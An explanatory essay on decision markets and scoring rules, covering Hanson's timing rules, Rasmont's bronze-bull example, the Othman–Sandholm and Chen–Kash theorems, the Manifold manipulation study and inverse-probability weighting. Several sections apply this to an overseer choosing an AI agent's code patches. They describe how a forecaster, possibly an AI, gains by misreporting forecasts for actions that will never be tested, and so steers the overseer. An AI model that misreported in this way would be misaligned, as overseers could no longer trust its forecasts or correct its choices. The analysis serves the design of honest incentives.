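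Sometimes nobody knows in advance when the decision will be made. Hanson suggests treating every possible moment as a separate decision and including waiting among the options. In the two-coin case, traders would bet just before each moment on coin A, coin B and "wait". The contract on B would be called off unless the organiser chose B at that moment, without further news, so its fair price would be 0.59. The contract on A would be worth 0.60. If the reveal was certain to come before the next decision, "wait" would be worth 0.836, so the organiser would wait. The value of the coming information then raises the price of "wait" instead of inflating the price of B.

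An overseer can use the same device by asking for separate forecasts for merging now, rejecting now and waiting for Wednesday's load test. The forecast for waiting is the hardest to make, because it depends on what the overseer will do after the test. Markets would also have to keep attracting traders even though most decisions would end in "wait" and the trades would be refunded.

A second game on Manifold came closer to Hanson's rules. The site's users played best-of-seven rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, who committed to his move before each round's market opened. For each of the three moves, traders bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played that move in that round. At 4:20 p.m., Manifold played the move with the highest price, and bets on the other two were refunded. Tumbles, the insider, could trade until 12 hours before the close. Manifold won 4–3. Random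 play would win such a match half the time, so the result is little evidence for or against decision markets.

Hanson's timing rules deal well with news from outside the market, such as a load test or the reveal of a coin. They help less with knowledge that traders hold and reveal by trading. However short the trading period, some trades come before others, so an early trader has to guess what later trades will reveal.

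### Who pushes an option into first place

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, thinks this leftover bias affects only options that are not going to win. He agrees that traders may pay too much for an unlikely option, because they expect a refund unless somebody discovers that it is good. But the trader whose purchase moves the option into first place can't reason this way, because that trader caused the execution and can no longer treat it as a sign that somebody else knows something.

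Soares asks you to suppose that an organiser will flip a coin if its price closes above 50 cents, and that you believe it has a 40 percent chance of heads. With five minutes left, you accidentally bid the price up from 40 cents to 51. It would be mad to infer from the new price that somebody must have found the coin to be good, so you should sell. Soares concludes that nobody should bid an option into first place unless they themselves believe it belongs there, and so the winning option is a sound choice even if the other prices are unreliable. He leaves open whether someone rich enough, with an interest in a bad option, could push it through anyway.

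Other participants in the discussion supported him with a case in which all traders have the same information. If everyone bought B above 0.60 in the hope that somebody else knew its nature, the organiser would flip it, and the buyers would receive 0.59 on average. Uninformed buyers lose money when too few other traders are investigating, and investigating then becomes more profitable.

Dynomight accepts that a trader who knows theirs is the last bid has a reason to bid what they believe, because they face no uncertainty about the closing price. But this is little reassurance about the market as a whole, because a market is meant to combine the beliefs of people who disagree. Each trader has to estimate the outcome given that the option wins, and its winning is evidence about what the others know. If honest bidding is safest at the end, traders may also wait until the last second, when nobody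 has time to respond to what their bids reveal. Dynomight challenged the other side to state the assumptions under which prices would converge to causal forecasts.

The version with the sudden close shows that Soares's argument needs at least one such assumption. Suppose B is priced at 0.59, and a trader who knows nothing about its nature pays 0.61 for a contract, which moves B ahead of A. If trading ends before B's nature is revealed, the trader loses 2 cents on average. If B's nature is revealed first, the trader gains an average of 0.59 × 39, or 23 cents. The purchase is profitable even though the trader considers A the better coin. Moving an option into first place commits a trader to it only if no news can arrive afterwards, which is what Hanson's timing rules are meant to ensure.

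Traders' existing holdings can also give them an incentive to misreport. A trader who has bought many contracts on an option at 45 cents, and thinks they are worth 48, expects to profit if the option is chosen and gets a refund if it is not. If the rival option is trading at 50, the trader may gain overall by buying a few more contracts at a small loss to push the price above 50. A fixed closing time does not remove this incentive.

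### Changing the payout

Dynomight proved that no payout rule can remove the bias from called-off bets, even one more elaborate than paying 1 or 0. Suppose a trader pays x, the price closes at y, and the outcome is z. Capital letters denote the quantities the trader is still uncertain about. The organiser may pay any amount f(x, y, z), except that if the price closes below a threshold c, the action does not go ahead and the trader gets x back.

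Now compare two traders who agree about everything that could happen at or above the threshold and disagree about the cases below it. With a threshold of 50 cents, their beliefs might be these:

| | First trader | Second trader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the price closes below 50 cents | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of heads if it closes at 50 cents or above | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of heads if it closes below 50 cents | 20% | 50% |
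| Overall chance of heads | 40% | 55% |

Both expect a refund half the time. In the other half they expect the same payout under any rule f, so they will pay the same amount for the contract. Their causal forecasts, in the last row, still differ by 15 points. Their bids can't reveal this difference under any f, because they disagree only about cases in which f never applies.

The proof first published contained an error. Dynomight had required the two traders to agree only on the average outcome above the threshold. A reader, Baram Sosis, noticed that this was too weak, because traders who agree on an average can still expect different payouts if f depends on the closing price or is not linear in the outcome. The corrected version requires them to agree on the whole joint distribution of closing price and outcome at or above the threshold:

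P₁[(Y, Z) | Y ≥ c] = P₂[(Y, Z) | Y ≥ c]

In the example, that means the traders must also agree on the probability of each closing price above 50 cents and on the chance of heads given that price.

A commenter objected that in a decision market with two coins, the threshold for one coin is the other's price, not a constant. Dynomight replied that the proof still seems to work if the threshold is random and the payout may depend on it. The commenter's second objection, which is stronger, is that an organiser who only wants to choose the better coin needs a correct ranking at the close, not every trader's overall forecast. The theorem rules out reading a trader's causal forecast from an earlier bid, but it doesn't rule out a correct final ranking. It is compatible with the best case for binding, in which the traders have shared all their information by the end, and with schemes that sometimes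 execute the losing action at random, since bets on that action then pay out.

### The Bronze Bull and the Bailout

The two-coin example depends on a trick coin and an organiser who reveals its nature. Rasmont, another critic of futarchy, argues that a market that makes decisions can go wrong without either, because traders' beliefs about what a decision signifies can provide a common cause.

He imagines a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue would do slightly more harm than good. But traders may think the market would approve the statue only if the economy were strong enough to waste money on it, and would reject it in hard times. Contracts that pay out on national welfare if the bull is built are then worth more than contracts that pay out on national welfare if it is not, so the market approves the bull.

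In a worked case of his model, good and bad times are equally likely, and welfare is 0.5 higher in good times. The bull lowers welfare by 0.05 either way.

| | Good times | Bad times |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Welfare without the bull | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Welfare with the bull | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Chance of approval | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Approval makes good times 80 percent likely, and rejection makes them 20 percent likely. The two contracts are therefore worth

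- if approved: 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × (−0.05) = 0.35
- if rejected: 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.00 = 0.10

The conditional gap is +0.25 although the effect of the bull is −0.05. Rasmont notes that a trader who ignored the signal and priced the contracts by the effect alone would lose money. That trader would value the approval contract at 0.20 and sell it at 0.30, even though it is worth 0.35.

A bailout is the reverse case. Suppose a stimulus package raises welfare by 0.05, but people associate it with a looming crisis, so its chance of approval is 20 percent in good times and 80 percent in bad. The approval contract is worth 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.15 and the rejection contract is worth 0.40, so choosing the option with the higher price means rejecting a helpful policy.

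Rasmont adds that the distortion is greatest when traders are least sure about the state of the economy, which is when a market should be most useful. If traders put the chance of good times at 95 percent, the gap in favour of the bull shrinks from 0.25 to 0.03.

### Where the link to good times comes from

All of this depends on the 80 and 20 percent figures, which Rasmont chooses to set how strongly approval is correlated with good times. He then calculates the contract values from them. In a binding market the prices lead to approval, but he does not derive the chance of approval from the contract values.

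When the forecasts make the decision, prices of 0.35 and 0.10 lead the organiser to approve the bull every time, in good times and bad. Approval is then no longer a sign of good times, so the approval contract is worth 0.20.

Approval can depend on the economy only if the prices do, so traders must learn something about the economy before the market closes. Suppose they do, and price both contracts accordingly. Good economic news raises the approval contract to 0.45 and the rejection contract to 0.50, while bad news lowers them to −0.05 and 0. The rejection contract is 0.05 higher in both cases, so the bull is never built.

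Rasmont expects a different result because trading ties up money. A trader with private news about the economy would have to bet on both contracts, and would earn nothing on the one that ends in a refund. If traders share a belief that bulls go with good times, each can tie up less money by betting only on the contract that the news makes likely to count. The belief then persists because it is useful, as in a sunspot equilibrium, where an arbitrary belief comes true because everyone acts on it.

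The trades in this story support the belief only when the news is good. A trader with good news expects approval and buys approval contracts, which makes approval more likely. A trader with bad news expects rejection but sells rejection contracts, because they are priced at 0.10 and worth nothing in bad times. Selling them lowers their price and makes rejection less likely. To bring about the expected rejection, someone would also have to sell approval contracts, but the reason for relying on the belief was to avoid spending that money.

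A weaker version of the problem remains. Suppose everyone expects approval, and the approval contract trades at its fair value of 0.20. The rejection contract trades at only 0.10, because traders assume that only a disaster could lead to rejection. Its fair value is 0.25, but nobody finds out because the bull is always approved. A trader with enough money could buy rejection contracts until their price passed 0.20, which would force a rejection, and then profit. A small trader who bought a few at 0.11 would only get a refund, because the price would stay too low to change the decision.

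So the bull can win in a binding market, but Rasmont has not shown that it usually would. His circumstantial evidence is that bets on car features at Ford were overpriced. In the passage he quotes, Cowgill and Zitzewitz say that Ford may have unwound bets on features it never showed to customers, but their 2013 draft reports that Ford eventually tested every feature. Even if Ford did unwind some bets, the overpricing cannot show what happens when prices decide, because the prices had no direct power over Ford's decisions, as Rasmont acknowledges. Hanson has not shown that such failures are rare when prices decide, either. His decision trees for the two coins and Rasmont's equations give all traders the same information, but the dispute is about traders who know different things and learn from one another until the market closes.

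The model is more convincing for markets that only advise. Governments may well build monuments in good times, and an engineering team may attempt cosmetic rewrites only when the payment service is running smoothly. In those cases, the action is linked to good times because the people deciding choose to act then. Forecasts for the rewrites would look excellent, and an agent rewarded on those forecasts would learn to propose more rewrites.

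### The rejected action's forecast

Even at the close, with all information shared, a binding rule makes only one forecast costly to get wrong. A trader who buys a contract on action A at price p has an expected profit of

q × (E[Y_A | I] − p)

A wrong price gives someone a profit only on the action that goes ahead, where q is 1. For a rejected action, q is 0, so the profit is zero at any price. Its price might be accurate, but no trader loses money if it isn't.

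Suppose the outage forecasts of 12, 9 and 20 percent for the three patches are market prices. The overseer would merge the second patch. If its real risk is 15 percent, traders can profit by buying outage contracts at 9 cents, which raises the forecast. Once the forecast passes 12 percent, the overseer switches to the first patch. An error that makes a patch look safer than it is therefore tends to be discovered, because it leads the overseer to merge the patch.

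An error that makes a patch look worse than it is can persist. Suppose the real risk of the third patch is 5 percent. A trader who knows this and sells outage contracts at 20 cents only gets refunds unless the sales push the forecast below 9 percent. Lowering the forecast from 20 to 12 percent therefore earns nothing. A trader with enough money to push it below 9 percent profits on every contract, since each sold for more than 5 cents.

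The same limit applies to a single forecaster. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), which cites a theorem by Oesterheld and Conitzer, when the decision depends on the reports, a principal can get truthful reports only of the recommended action's expected utility. That may be enough for an overseer who only wants to pick one patch. An overseer who also trains the agent on all three forecasts gives rewards of 0.88, 0.91 and 0.80, but only the second patch will be tested. If the forecasters are wrongly pessimistic about patches like the third, the agent learns to stop writing them, and no test will reveal the mistake.

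## How forecasters gain by misreporting when the best-looking action is always taken

If the overseer always takes the action with the best forecast, a forecaster can choose which of its forecasts will count towards its score, because nobody tests the rejected actions. That gives it a reason to misreport even when no hidden knowledge links the choice to the outcome.

### One forecaster and a Brier score

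Suppose the overseer wants to take whichever of two actions is more likely to succeed. The forecaster knows that action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1. The overseer takes the action with the higher forecast, r, and scores the forecaster by the Brier loss on that forecast, which is (1 − r)² if the action succeeds and r² if it fails.

| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | Expected loss |
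|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | A | 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | B | 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 |

Lying about A cuts the forecaster's expected loss by more than half and lowers the overseer's chance of success from 60 to 10 percent. The forecaster is not penalized for the lie, because nobody tries A. The forecast for B is accurate, so an auditor who compared the forecaster's scored predictions with the outcomes would find nothing wrong.

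When a forecaster is honest about the action taken, its expected loss is p(1 − p), where p is the action's probability of success. This loss is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so the forecaster prefers actions with predictable outcomes, whether they are almost certain to succeed or to fail. With two actions, its interests conflict with the overseer's whenever the worse action's probability of success is further from 0.5 than the better one's.

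The three patches with outage risks of 12, 9 and 20 percent give the forecaster no reason to misreport. Its expected losses on them are about 0.106, 0.082 and 0.160, so the safest patch happens to be the most predictable. If the agent adds a fourth patch with a 95 percent risk, the forecaster's expected loss on that patch is only 0.048. The forecaster can get the fourth patch merged by reporting its risk honestly and claiming that the other three carry a risk of 99 percent.

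The overseer could prevent this by refusing any patch with a forecast above a ceiling, such as 15 percent. It might then merge nothing, and would have to decide how to score the forecaster in that case. If the forecaster gets a loss of zero when nothing is merged, it does best by predicting disaster for every patch. If the overseer instead gives a reward of 1 minus the loss after a merge and zero otherwise, the forecaster gains by getting something merged, however risky the patches are.

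### Scores that work for one forecaster

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave the first formal analysis of this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Let the overseer pay f(r) if the chosen action succeeds and g(r) if it fails, where r is the forecast for that action. A forecaster who reports its true belief p then expects

h(p) = p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p)

For the Brier score, with losses counted as negative payments, h(p) = −p(1 − p).

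Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule gives the right incentives when the overseer takes the action with the highest forecast. A rule is symmetric if it treats a forecast of r for success exactly like a forecast of r for failure, as the Brier score and the usual logarithmic score do. Under such a rule, the expected score from an honest forecast, h(p), equals h(1 − p). If the rule is also strictly proper, h is strictly convex (its graph curves upwards throughout), so its lowest point is at 0.5. An honest forecaster then expects the same score from an action that succeeds 10 percent of the time as from one that succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a higher score than from one that succeeds 60 percent of the time. Robert Winkler's family of asymmetric rules fails for a similar reason. Under these rules, the expected score is lowest at a chosen baseline probability, and below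 that baseline it rises as success becomes less likely.

The rules that work for one forecaster have an h that strictly increases from 0 to 1. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) restates this condition along with two others: f and g must be twice differentiable, and honesty must be the unique best report about an action that is certain to go ahead. Whichever action the forecaster steers the overseer towards, its expected score is at most h(p) for that action, and it reaches h(p) only by reporting p truthfully. Since h is increasing, h(p) is highest for the action most likely to succeed, which is the one the overseer takes after an honest report. If h falls anywhere, the forecaster would rather have the worse action tested for some pair of probabilities, as in the Brier example.

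One rule of this kind pays 2r − r² after a success and −r² after a failure. These are the Brier payments with a bonus of 1 for success, and they give h(p) = p². In the example, the forecaster's expected pay is now 0.36 if it reports honestly and 0.01 if it steers the overseer to B. With the bonus, the forecaster gains when the action succeeds, as the overseer does.

Even these rules can't make the forecaster care about the rejected action. Take two forecasters who both give A a 0.6 chance of success, while one gives B 0.1 and the other gives it 0.2. Either set of reports leads the overseer to A. Because the forecasters agree about A, they also agree on how much each set of reports will earn. A strictly proper rule would have to make each of them strictly prefer its own set, which is impossible. The same argument applies whenever the reports fully determine the action. Othman and Sandholm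 therefore settled for a weaker property, quasi-strict properness, under which honesty is optimal and no optimal report misstates the forecast for an action that the overseer might take. (Their own definition broke down when two actions tied, and Chen and Kash repaired it.)

### Other decision rules

An overseer may not want to take the action with the highest forecast. For example, an overseer who distrusts rewrites might keep the existing code unless a rewrite is at least ten percentage points more likely to run without trouble. Suppose the forecaster believes this chance is 0.60 for the existing code and 0.65 for the rewrite. If it reports honestly, the overseer keeps the existing code, and the forecaster's expected score under the bonus rule is 0.36. The forecaster can raise that to about 0.42 by reporting only 0.54 for the existing code, which gets the rewrite merged.

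Chen and Kash show how to fit the score to the decision rule. Their scoring rules can vary the payment by action, which Othman and Sandholm's did not need to do. In this example, the overseer can add 0.01 to the forecaster's pay whenever the existing code stays, and another 0.20 if it then runs without trouble. An honest forecaster's expected pay for the existing code becomes (p + 0.10)², or 0.49 here, where p is the chance that the code runs without trouble. The forecaster now prefers the rewrite exactly when its chance of success is more than ten percentage points higher, which matches the overseer's decision rule.

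Their main theorem covers every decision rule, including rules that choose at random. Let P be the full set of forecasts, D(i) the probability that the rule takes action i after seeing P, and G(P) the forecaster's expected pay if P is what it believes. A score that is finite, except perhaps when something happens that the forecaster called impossible, is proper if and only if G is convex and the payment for action i and outcome o is

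S(i, o) = G(P) − G′(P) · P + G′(i, o) / D(i)

where G′ is the slope of G, with one component for each action and outcome, and the dot stands for multiplying matching components and adding them up. The slope must be zero for any action with no chance of going ahead, so the forecaster's expected pay cannot depend on a forecast that nobody will test. A rule that always pays nothing meets this condition and is proper, but it gives no reason to be accurate.

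Strict properness requires G to be strictly convex, and the zero slopes often make that impossible. Chen and Kash prove that no strictly proper score exists if some action has no chance of execution and the forecaster can change the report for it without altering any action's chance. A strictly proper score does exist if every action always has some chance of execution. They do not settle whether one exists under rules that meet neither condition.

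The theorem also covers outcomes with more than two grades, such as a serious outage, a minor one and none. If the overseer attaches a utility u to each grade and takes the action with the highest expected utility U, Chen and Kash suggest paying 2U × u − U². If no utility is negative, an honest forecaster expects to be paid U² and so wants the best action chosen. But the report affects this payment only through U, so a forecaster can overstate the chance of a minor outage and understate the chances of a serious one and of none without losing anything, as long as U stays the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem describes the same limit.

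### A trader who improves the wrong price

The success bonus stops working when several forecasters share a market. Hanson's market scoring rule makes a market from a score by letting traders take turns changing the current forecast. Each trader receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's, and so earns money only by improving the forecast. Because each trader's new score is subtracted from the next trader's payment, the organiser pays out only the difference between the final and initial scores, however many people trade. A decision market makes these payments only for the action that goes ahead.

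Suppose the market gives A a 0.6 chance of success, which is correct, and B a 0.3 chance, when B's real chance is 0.5. With the Brier score, a trader who moves a price from x to y expects to gain (p − x)² − (p − y)² if the overseer takes that action. The trader who has spotted the error in B's price can correct it or overshoot:

| Trader's new price for B | Action taken | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
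| 0.50 | A | 0 |
| 0.61 | B | 0.20² − 0.11² = 0.0279 |

A trader who sets B's price correctly earns nothing, because A still has the highest price and the trader has not changed it. Overshooting by 11 points puts B first, which earns the trader money but lowers the overseer's chance of success from 60 to 50 percent. At these prices, pushing B into first place is profitable whenever B's real chance of success is above 45 percent.

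The bonus for success can't help, because it is in the scores of both the old and the new forecast and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Othman and Sandholm proved that when the overseer takes the action with the highest forecast, no scoring rule gives every trader who expects to trade last a strict reason to be honest.

This sketch of the proof follows the example. Suppose A's price a is correct and B's price x is too low. If B's real chance were exactly a, moving its price from x to a would produce an expected gain under any strictly proper score. Expected scores change smoothly with the real chance, so there is still a gain if B is very slightly worse than A. The trader therefore profits by moving B's price just above a, whereas an honest correction leaves A with the higher price and earns nothing.

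Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manipulation in the opposite direction in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. A project manager will hire whichever of two developers the market thinks more likely to finish on time. The market gives developer A 60 percent and developer B 80 percent, but an expert believes A's figure should be 70 and B's is right. If the manager hires B, the expert earns nothing for knowing more about A. So the expert raises A to 70 and lowers B to below 70. The manager then hires A, the weaker candidate, and the expert is rewarded for improving A's forecast.

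A trader can gain more by understating the leading action than by overstating the runner-up. In the Brier example, a trader who sets B to its true 0.50 and A to 0.49 expects to gain 0.04, compared with 0.0279 for raising B to 0.61 and leaving A alone. Lowering A is also riskier, because if someone later puts A back ahead of B, the overseer takes A and the trader expects to lose 0.0121 for making A's price less accurate. A trader who had only raised B would lose nothing.

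Other traders have little reason to correct the distorted price. A trader who knows the truth can earn a little by lowering B from 0.61 towards 0.60, but earns nothing by lowering it further, because the overseer then takes A. Chen and Kash point out that a trader who is sure the closing prices will be right, whatever anyone does now, has no reason to manipulate them, but someone trading just before the close can't be sure of that.

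Chen and Kash also consider occasionally picking a trader at random and paying them the whole score instead of the improvement. With the bonus rule, a chosen trader who expects to be the last would get 0.36 by correcting B to 0.50, and 0.25 − 0.0121, or about 0.24, by pushing it to 0.61. Honest reporting again earns more, but each such offer breaks the chain of payments and adds to what the organiser may have to pay.

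Choosing at random does not remove the problem by itself. In another of their examples, the overseer picks each of two actions with a probability proportional to its forecast, and the score is strictly proper for a single expert. The market prices are 0.8 and 0.7, and both are right. A trader who agrees with them can still expect to gain 0.005 by changing both to 0.75. The trader earns the new forecast's score minus the old one's. The change makes success slightly less likely, which lowers the old forecast's score more than the new one's. The overseer then sees two identical prices, and the next trader has no reason to change them. Chen and colleagues proved that the combination that works is to give every action some chance of being taken and to adjust the scores to match those chances.

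### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

So far the forecasters have cared only about their scores. An employee may want a project to go ahead for other reasons, and an AI forecaster might too if its training rewarded it for getting proposals approved. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, shows that the principal can offset such an interest by giving the expert a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision itself.

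In Boutilier's example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and in a banquet hall otherwise, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor uses the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 40 percent, the real chance is 30 percent, and the use of the hall is worth 0.20 to the forecaster on the scale of the Brier score. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.21 if she reports 30 percent and 0.22 if she reports 40 percent, but the false report also gains her the 0.20, so her net loss is only 0.02. If the mayor deducts 0.20 from her pay whenever he uses the hall, her net loss from lying rises to 0.22, which is more than the 0.21 she loses by being honest. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting is a proper score minus the expert's own benefit.

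The forecaster might refuse to take part on those terms, since she could say nothing and hope that the mayor chooses the hall anyway. A flat payment of 0.45 solves this. If she is honest, her expected Brier loss is at most 0.25, so she expects at least 0.20, the most she could get by staying silent. An expert with a large interest in the decision is therefore expensive to consult, and Boutilier advises choosing experts whose interests are small or close to the principal's.

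The mayor doesn't have to reveal his threshold. He only has to promise the deduction, and the forecaster has to be able to check afterwards which venue he used. He also needs to know what each venue is worth to her, in each kind of weather if the value depends on it. If he knows each value to within δ, she can gain at most 2δ by lying, or δ if he always errs in the same direction, for example by using his lowest estimate every time.

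A small gain can make a large misreport worthwhile, because a quadratic score barely penalizes small errors. Suppose the hall is worth 0.25 to the forecaster and the mayor deducts only 0.20. The remaining 0.05 gives the forecaster a reason to report 40 percent whenever the real chance of rain is between about 18 and 40 percent. Multiplying the Brier score by ten narrows that range to between 33 and 40 percent, where the mayor loses less by choosing the wrong venue, but it also raises the stakes for both of them.

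Boutilier assumes that the principal sees the outcome whatever he decides. This holds for the mayor, who learns whether it rained even if he used the hall, but not for the overseer, who never learns whether a rejected patch would have caused an outage. With a single forecaster, the overseer can deal with both problems by subtracting the forecaster's benefit from the success-bonus score. The forecaster's total reward is then the bonus score, which already favours honesty. But the benefit is hard to find out, especially in a market whose traders may be anonymous.

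### How long a pushed price lasts

If the organiser can't offset a trader's outside interest, the remaining protection is for other traders to notice a distorted price and correct it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's influential 2004 review of prediction markets concluded that attempts at manipulation had little visible effect, except briefly. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) tested this on Manifold, the site that later hosted the two-coin market.

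Between December 2023 and April 2024 they assigned 817 markets at random to three groups. In one group they bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points, in another they bought enough "no" shares to lower it by 5 points, and they left the third alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60. The gap between the raised and lowered markets shrank slowly:

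| Time since the trade | Gap in average price |
|---|---|
| At once | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders had undone a quarter of the distortion after a week and less than half of it after two months. They corrected busier markets faster, undoing 33 percent of the distortion within a week in markets with more traders than the median, compared with 17 percent in the rest. They also undid 47 percent within a week on questions that appeared on Metaculus, where they could find a second opinion, compared with 23 percent on other questions, although that difference is only weakly significant.

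The markets were small, with 27 traders on average at the time of the push. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market in which moving the price by 5 points would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play money, worth $2 as a charitable donation. But low stakes do not seem to fully explain why the pushes lasted. In a follow-up on 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, they moved prices by 4 points, at a total cost of about $1,700. The gap again narrowed but remained visible on each of the six days with complete data. The pushes may have lasted because they were small enough to look plausible. A much larger push might arouse suspicion, but a determined manipulator could make a series of small trades instead.

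These were ordinary prediction markets, in which anyone who corrects a price can expect to profit. In a decision market, correcting a price may earn nothing if the correction changes the decision, so distortions could last longer. But an important decision would attract more traders and more scrutiny than a typical Manifold question. A 5-point push would change the overseer's choice only when the leading options are close together, and choosing the wrong one then does little harm if the other prices are accurate.

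### Proposers who trade on their own proposals

The person who proposes an action often has the most to gain from its approval. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, examines what this means for blockchain organisations that approve a proposal if their token trades at a sufficiently higher price conditional on approval than on rejection.

A proposer can support the approval price by buying from everyone who wants to sell. This costs the overpayment per token times the number of tokens sceptics sell. In one of the post's examples, a proposer asks for $1 million for work the organisation does not need. Supporting the price costs 4 cents per token, so if sceptics sell 10 million tokens, the proposer overpays by $400,000 to receive $1 million. If the attempt fails, the organisation rejects the proposal, the trades unwind, and the proposer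 loses little more than the cost of submitting it.

Sceptics may not sell enough to stop this. A token holder who sells in the approval market leaves the organisation if the proposal passes, and one who expects only slight damage may prefer to stay. Outsiders could bet against the proposal where the market allows it, but they risk losing to a proposer who has left out something good about the plan. A vague proposal increases that risk, so it can deter the people best placed to oppose a bad plan from betting against it.

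Even accurate prices can favour a harmful proposal if the proposer can threaten to damage the organisation after a rejection. Approval is then better than rejection, although the organisation would do better with a firm policy of ignoring threats. For these reasons the post recommends that trusted reviewers screen proposals before trading begins. It concedes that the reviewers could let bad proposals through and block good ones.

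One commenter called the problem more theoretical than practical. He argued that if an organisation approves a payment that takes 2 percent of its value, traders should expect it to approve more such payments. They would then value the token at well over 2 percent less if the proposal passes, which would make it harder to pass. His example was a request for an overpaid job. It might have cost an organisation he knew 1 or 2 percent of its value, but it would have led him to trade the organisation's token at a discount of 5 to 10 percent.

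This defence relies on a selection effect. Much of the extra discount reflects what approval would reveal about the organisation's existing weakness, and only part reflects harm the proposal would cause. The post's author accepts that this effect can protect the organisation, but replies that many holders would still not sell, and that proposers can exploit the effect with proposals that tend to pass only when good news arrives. The examples on both sides are hypothetical or personal, so they do not show how often such manipulation would succeed.

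## Executing some actions at random

An overseer can choose partly at random, so that every action has some chance of being carried out. Forecasters then can't safely give false forecasts for actions the overseer would otherwise reject. A decision rule that gives every action some chance of being chosen has full support.

Full support is not enough, because forecasters' expected scores still depend more on the actions that are likely to go ahead. The overseer must also divide each score by the probability with which it executed the scored action, a correction called inverse-probability weighting. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, compare the overseer to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. But if a question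 with a one in ten chance of being marked counts ten times as much, a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked everything.

### The theorem and its converse

Let d_A be the probability that the overseer executes action A after seeing the final forecasts. Let Q_A(o) be the probability that the forecaster privately gives to outcome o if A goes ahead, and let P_A be the forecaster's report. Choose any strictly proper score s, such as the Brier score with losses counted as negative payments. If the overseer executes A and observes o, it pays s(P_A, o) / d_A. The forecaster's expected payment is

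Σ_A d_A × Σ_o Q_A(o) × s(P_A, o) / d_A = Σ_A Σ_o Q_A(o) × s(P_A, o)

The execution probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the expected scores for all the actions, as if the overseer were going to test every one. This sum is the same whichever action the overseer favours. Each term is highest only when P_A equals Q_A, so a forecaster must report honestly on every action to get the highest expected score. In a market, a trader earns the new forecast's score minus the old one's, and the probabilities cancel from both scores. An earlier trader's expected earnings therefore stay the same even if later traders change the decision.

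Chen and colleagues also prove the converse, that a market cannot be strictly proper without full support. The reasoning is the same as for a single forecaster whose reports fully determine the action. If some set of final forecasts gives action A no chance of being taken, two traders who disagree only about A expect the same payment from any given report, so no scoring rule can make both strictly prefer to report honestly.

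The result for a single forecaster is slightly weaker. The overseer may rule out an action after some forecasts, but there must be another forecast arbitrarily close to each of these after which every action has some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues doubt that this exception has any practical use.

The overseer can choose the probabilities after seeing the final forecasts, as long as the forecasters trust it to keep every probability above zero and to divide by the probabilities it chose. The theorem assumes that forecasters care only about expected payments and consider one report at a time. A trader who plans to trade again may still mislead the others to profit from correcting them later, as in an ordinary prediction market.

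### Correcting a price that looks too low

In the earlier example of exaggeration, the market gave A a 0.6 chance of success, which was right, and B a 0.3 chance, when B's real chance was 0.5. Suppose the overseer executes the favourite, A, 95 percent of the time and B 5 percent of the time. A trader who moves B from 0.3 to 0.5 improves the Brier score by 0.24 if B succeeds and worsens it by 0.16 if B fails. Dividing by 0.05, the probability of executing B, turns these into a gain of 4.8 and a loss of 3.2. Success and failure are equally likely, so the trader expects to gain 0.8 if the overseer executes B. Since this happens 5 percent of the time, the overall expected gain is 0.04.

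The trader could instead have pushed B up to 0.61, making it the favourite. The table compares the trader's expected gains from three strategies, with and without weighting.

| Trader's new prices | Expected gain without weighting | Expected gain with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| B at 0.50, A unchanged (honest) | 0.0020 | 0.0400 |
| B at 0.61, A unchanged | 0.0265 | 0.0279 |
| B at 0.50, A at 0.49 | 0.0374 | 0.0279 |

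With random execution alone, an honest trader earns something, but one who exaggerates B still earns about thirteen times as much. With weighting, the honest trader earns the most. The trader who lowers A's price to 0.49 now takes the full penalty, on average, for making that price worse, even though the overseer rarely executes A.

### Why the selection effect goes too

Weighting also corrects the prices that early traders pay. Suppose a trader buys a contract on action A at price p, and the organiser divides all gains and losses by d_A. The trader doesn't know d_A yet, because it depends on where the prices end up, and those prices may reflect news about the outcome. For any given set of final forecasts, the trader's expected profit is

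d_A × (E[Y_A | final forecasts] − p) / d_A = E[Y_A | final forecasts] − p

Averaging over all the ways the market might end gives E[Y_A] − p. The fair price is therefore the causal forecast.

The two-coin market shows how much difference this makes. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being the heads coin, and traders learn which it is before the close. Say the organiser flips the favourite 95 percent of the time and the other coin 5 percent of the time. Without weighting, the fair price of B before the reveal is

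(0.59 × 0.95) / (0.59 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.05) = 0.96

With weighting it is 0.59, just below coin A's 0.60. Dynomight's theorem that no payout rule can remove the bias doesn't apply, because it assumes traders are certain to get a refund when the price closes below a threshold. The two traders in that example would have paid the same for a called-off bet, but would pay 40 and 55 cents for a weighted one.

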